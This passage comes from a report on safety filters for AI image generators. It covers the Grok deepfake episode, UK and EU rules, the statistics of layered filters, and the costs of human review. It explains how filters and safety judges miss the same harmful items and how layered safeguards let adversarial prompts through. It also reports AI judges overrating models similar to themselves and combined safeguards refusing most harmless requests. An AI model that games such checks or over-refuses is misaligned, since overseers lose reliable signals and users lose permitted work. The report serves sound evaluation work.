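Hash matching suits this duty because the platform already has the reported file and only needs to find its copies. Finding resized copies requires a perceptual hash. A bigger weakness is that victims have to discover the images before they can report them, and Grok's account posted nearly a million images every 48 hours at the height of the episode. Takedown also doesn't cover images that a user generates privately and never publishes.

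In Britain, sharing intimate images without consent is illegal, and the Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of such images, take steps to keep users from seeing them and remove them quickly. Ofcom, the regulator, began its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January, and the case was still open at the last update on 14 October. By then, X had fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography, and Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

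The British law also had a gap like the one in X's own restrictions. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the act did not cover that kind of generation. Ofcom could therefore examine what appeared on X but not what the chatbot made for a user in private.

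From 2 December 2026, the EU will ban AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The ban comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force, unlike the proposed changes to data protection law. According to the legal text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if it offers a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks adequate safeguards. An organisation or person operating the system breaks the rule only by deliberately using it to make such images. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

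*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' explanation, which is not binding by itself but guides courts and authorities. The explanation lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt checks and content filters among the possible safeguards. The safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, but the explanation gives no maximum failure rate. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may make this clearer.

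According to the explanation, a company whose system is intended for intimate images should also have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The ban excludes partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would probably fall outside it. Other laws, including data protection laws, may still apply to them.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it could enforce the ones it had. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, but X did not assess Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports. The European Commission's investigation of X was still pending in early December. Vergnolle's criticism is fair in X's case, but many undressing tools are separate apps, and the Act covers those mainly through the services where people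 find them. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent the spread of such apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

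## How errors at different stages combine

Grok's restrictions failed partly because people could reach the generator in ways the restrictions didn't cover. Even when every request passes through several filters, an unsafe picture gets out if all of them miss it. Developers usually stack filters hoping that one will catch what another misses, but this works less well the more often the filters miss the same things.

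### Two filters

Suppose two filters miss shares m1 and m2 of harmful items. For each harmful item, write 1 if a filter misses it and 0 if it doesn't. The correlation ρ between the two lists of ones and zeros is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

ρ = (share missed by both − m1·m2) / √(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

Rearranging gives

share missed by both = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

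If each filter misses 10% of harmful items, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When either filter can block an item, the share of harmless items blocked is the sum of the two false positive rates minus the share that both filters flag. The table assumes that each filter has a false positive rate of 5% and that the correlation is the same for misses and false positives.

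| Correlation | Harmful items both filters miss | Harmless items at least one filter flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |

Independent filters therefore cut misses tenfold and nearly double the false flags. The worst pair would miss the same harmful items but wrongly flag different harmless ones. If a developer instead blocks an item only when both filters flag it, and their errors are independent, false flags fall to 0.25% but misses rise to 19%.

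Combining filters with opposite weaknesses leaves at least one of those weaknesses in place. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared language models as text moderators. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. A system that blocked anything either model flagged would block at least 85% of harmless content, while one that required both to agree would miss at least 54% of harmful content.

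OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 can be used to estimate the correlation between the two checks' misses in a real product. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 156 of the 685 pictures that broke the policy, and the image check missed 87. 27 pictures got past both checks, compared with about 20 expected if the misses were independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.08. In thinking mode, the correlation was about 0.02. The two checks were nearly independent, probably because one examined the request and the other the picture. The true correlation could be higher, because these counts leave out unsafe pictures that both checks and the automated grader missed.

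*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) also found that text and image classifiers tended to miss different types of harmful content. Image classifiers caught 99.5% of sexual cases, compared with 21.4% for text classifiers. For hate, text classifiers caught 50% and image classifiers 30%, though there were only 12 cases.

### When the filters affect each other

The formula applies when both filters check the same item. In practice, one safeguard may change what the next one receives, for example by adding instructions to the prompt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on an older open language model, using prompts meant to get past them. Separate tests of six of the safeguards suggested that 47.3% of the harmful requests would get past all of them. When the six ran together, 57.3% got through, a modest improvement on the 64.7% that got past the best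 of the six alone. The seventh, a guard model, reduced successful requests from 74% to 3% by itself, although 19% succeeded in a different kind of test.

False refusals were also more common than expected. The combined safeguards refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests. The rate would probably be lower for everyday requests, since tests of this kind use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Still, a developer who tests each filter separately can underestimate both kinds of error.

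### Why filters miss the same items

Two filters with nothing in common can still miss the same items, because some items are hard for any filter. Suppose 10% of harmful images are hard, and each filter misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% overall. If their errors are otherwise independent, 6.8% of harmful images get past both filters, compared with 1% if all the images were equally hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar effect among the six weaker safeguards, where 71% of the correlation between failures disappeared once they accounted for how readily the model answered each harmful request without any safeguard.

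Filters built on the same component can make the same mistakes. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined five small image classifiers, four of which used CLIP to turn pictures into numbers. If CLIP assigns nearly the same numbers to a hateful symbol and a harmless drawing, all four will struggle to tell them apart. Researchers often pair one of the four, Q16, with NudeNet, the only one that doesn't use CLIP. Q16 covers many subjects but not sexual content, which NudeNet detects. Despite these differences, the pair still made many errors, with an F1 of 0.665.

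Filters with different designs can still miss the same images. Q16 and GPT-4V, a much larger OpenAI model, both failed to flag pictures of swastika tattoos and an antisemitic caricature. Qu and colleagues counted 58 hateful images that both missed. But their published error rates imply that GPT-4V missed only about 23 of the 160 images in the hate category, so the size of the overlap is unclear.

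Guard models built on large language models may share errors because they learned from similar data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did models with higher accuracy, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neither study tested safety filters, so these figures can't be used directly in the formula. They are still a reason to measure how much guard models' errors overlap, rather than assume that models from different companies make different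 mistakes.

In the best available comparison of image filters, Friedrich and colleagues ran four safety judges on 1.5 million photographs from MONET. LlavaGuard flagged 0.94%, Stable Diffusion's safety checker 1.18%, ShieldGemma 1.07% and Llama Guard 3 3.38%. At least one judge flagged 6.1%, close to the sum of the four rates, so more than nine in ten flagged images had a flag from only one judge. Each judge may catch harmful images the others miss, the judges may follow different policies, or most flags may be false alarms. Without human labels, the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

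Adding more filters won't help if their policies or training labels all leave out the same subject. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared safety classifiers, including LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, with a diverse group of human raters. All the classifiers missed a large share of what the raters considered biased.

Human review after a filter may not be an independent check, because moderators who see only flagged items can reverse false flags but can't find what the filter missed. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) notes that moderators usually see only content that users report or that other processes bring to their attention.

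### Judging a filter with its own classifier

If a developer removes every image that scores above 0.5 and checks the rest with the same classifier and threshold, the check will find nothing, however many harmful images the classifier missed. Aubin and colleagues had already filtered MONET, and none of the 1.5 million photographs had a MONET score above 0.5. The four other judges flagged 91,466 of them. Some of these were probably false alarms, and others may show violence, which MONET's detectors don't cover. But Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which mainly detects sexual content, flagged about 17,700 on its own.

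The same problem affects tests of a model trained on the filtered data, because the classifier will probably miss the same types of harmful image in the model's outputs.

A separate judge helps only as far as its misses differ from the filter's. The share of the filter's misses that the judge catches is

1 − (share missed by both) / m1

If the filter and the judge each miss 10% of the items they should catch, the judge catches 90% of the filter's misses when their errors are independent, 45% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and none when they miss the same items. Judges can also favour models similar to themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that language models marking other models' answers overrated those less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. They recommend checking each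 combination of judge and model against known answers.

Human labels can show how reliable a judge is, as in the comparison by Leng and colleagues. To find a filter's misses, people also have to label some images that the filter passed. If 1% of the passed images are harmful, a random sample of 400 will contain only about four harmful ones. A developer can find more by labelling images on which several judges disagree, but still needs a random sample to find harmful images that all the judges passed.

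Human labels have limits too. The three people who labelled UnsafeBench agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, and labellers who follow the developer's policy will repeat any gaps in it. Looking for patterns across many items can reveal errors that individual labels don't. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups conversations by topic and compares how concerning each group seems with how often the company's classifiers flagged it. The comparison showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

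### Conflicts between the three aims

Removing sexual images can reduce toxicity but increase bias, as when OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 removed more pictures of women than of men. Giving the remaining pictures of women more weight in training to correct the balance could then harm privacy. Extra weight acts much like repeating an image in the training data, so it could make the model more likely to reproduce portraits of these women. A developer could test for this by checking whether the most heavily weighted images appear in the model's outputs.

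Hiding faces and removing demographic details protects privacy but makes bias harder to measure. The audit of CommonPool's CLIP filter used faces and captions to estimate who had been excluded. Blurring the faces and removing group names would make that much harder. OpenAI needed racial tags on its test images to report that its child-abuse classifier missed more images of Black children. A developer can measure demographic balance before blurring and publish only totals, but outsiders can't check the work from those. Another option is to keep a small test set of people who agreed to take part, though it may not resemble the web.

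Removing toxic material can also leave a model with too few examples to moderate content well. Training a separate detector for moderation still requires someone to collect, view and store harmful pictures. Qu and colleagues labelled their 12,932 candidate images themselves to avoid exposing other people to them, and they share the dataset only on request and for research.

### What review costs users and workers

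Looking for misuse across an account's requests requires storing prompts and pictures, and human review means strangers see some of them. If people reviewed only 1 in 10,000 of the 4 billion pictures made with OpenAI's tools each week, they would see 400,000 pictures a week.

Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* that at least hundreds of contractors sometimes see the prompts and photographs that people give Microsoft's Copilot. Many requests are sexual, including some to shorten a real woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, and one worker said that faces are always visible. According to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), Microsoft told 404 Media that it uses customer data as described in its terms of use, including to improve products and enforce its code of conduct. The women in these photographs may not have accepted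 those terms, even if the users did.

These contractors, who are not moderators, choose the better of two edited versions of a photograph, judging partly by how well each follows the request. If Microsoft trains Copilot on their choices, Copilot could get better at making sexual edits of real people. Blurring faces would protect the people shown but make many edits impossible to judge. Filtering sexual requests out of this work would be better, though the filter would also miss some.

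The contractors described distress, and one "recoiled" at material promoting anorexia. Endicott (2026) says in *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images* that explicit requests arrive without warning. These accounts show that the work upsets some people, but not how often it causes lasting harm. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research on the mental health risks for investigators who view large amounts of traumatic material, and note that classifiers can reduce how much they have to see.

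### What developers would have to publish

To judge the whole pipeline, outsiders would need figures for each stage and for the stages together.

| Part of the pipeline | What a developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, policy, amount removed by category, and how each group's share changed |
| Each filter | Recall and false positive rate by category and group, measured on human labels |
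| Filters together | How many harmful items both caught, only one caught, or neither caught |
| Finished system | Unsafe pictures shown and harmless requests refused |
| Personal information | How much the data filters missed, and how often the model copied training images |
| Evaluation | Who or what judged the results, and any components shared with the filters |
| Review | What the company stores, for how long, and who can see it |

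Publishing exact thresholds might help people evade a filter, so a developer could reasonably show those only to auditors. Withholding the error rates is harder to justify.

Current documentation covers parts of this list. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 shows how its two checks worked together, but relies on an automated grader. OpenAI's card for the child-abuse classifier gives results for different groups of children and discusses the trade-off between precision and recall. Rodriguez and colleagues say companies worry that disclosing weaknesses could expose them to criticism or legal liability, which may explain why other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable cards.

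The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary, providers give the types and approximate amount of data, the main sources, and a general description of how they removed illegal content. The template does not require them to report how much harmful material their filters missed, how much harmless material the filters removed, or which groups this removal affected most.
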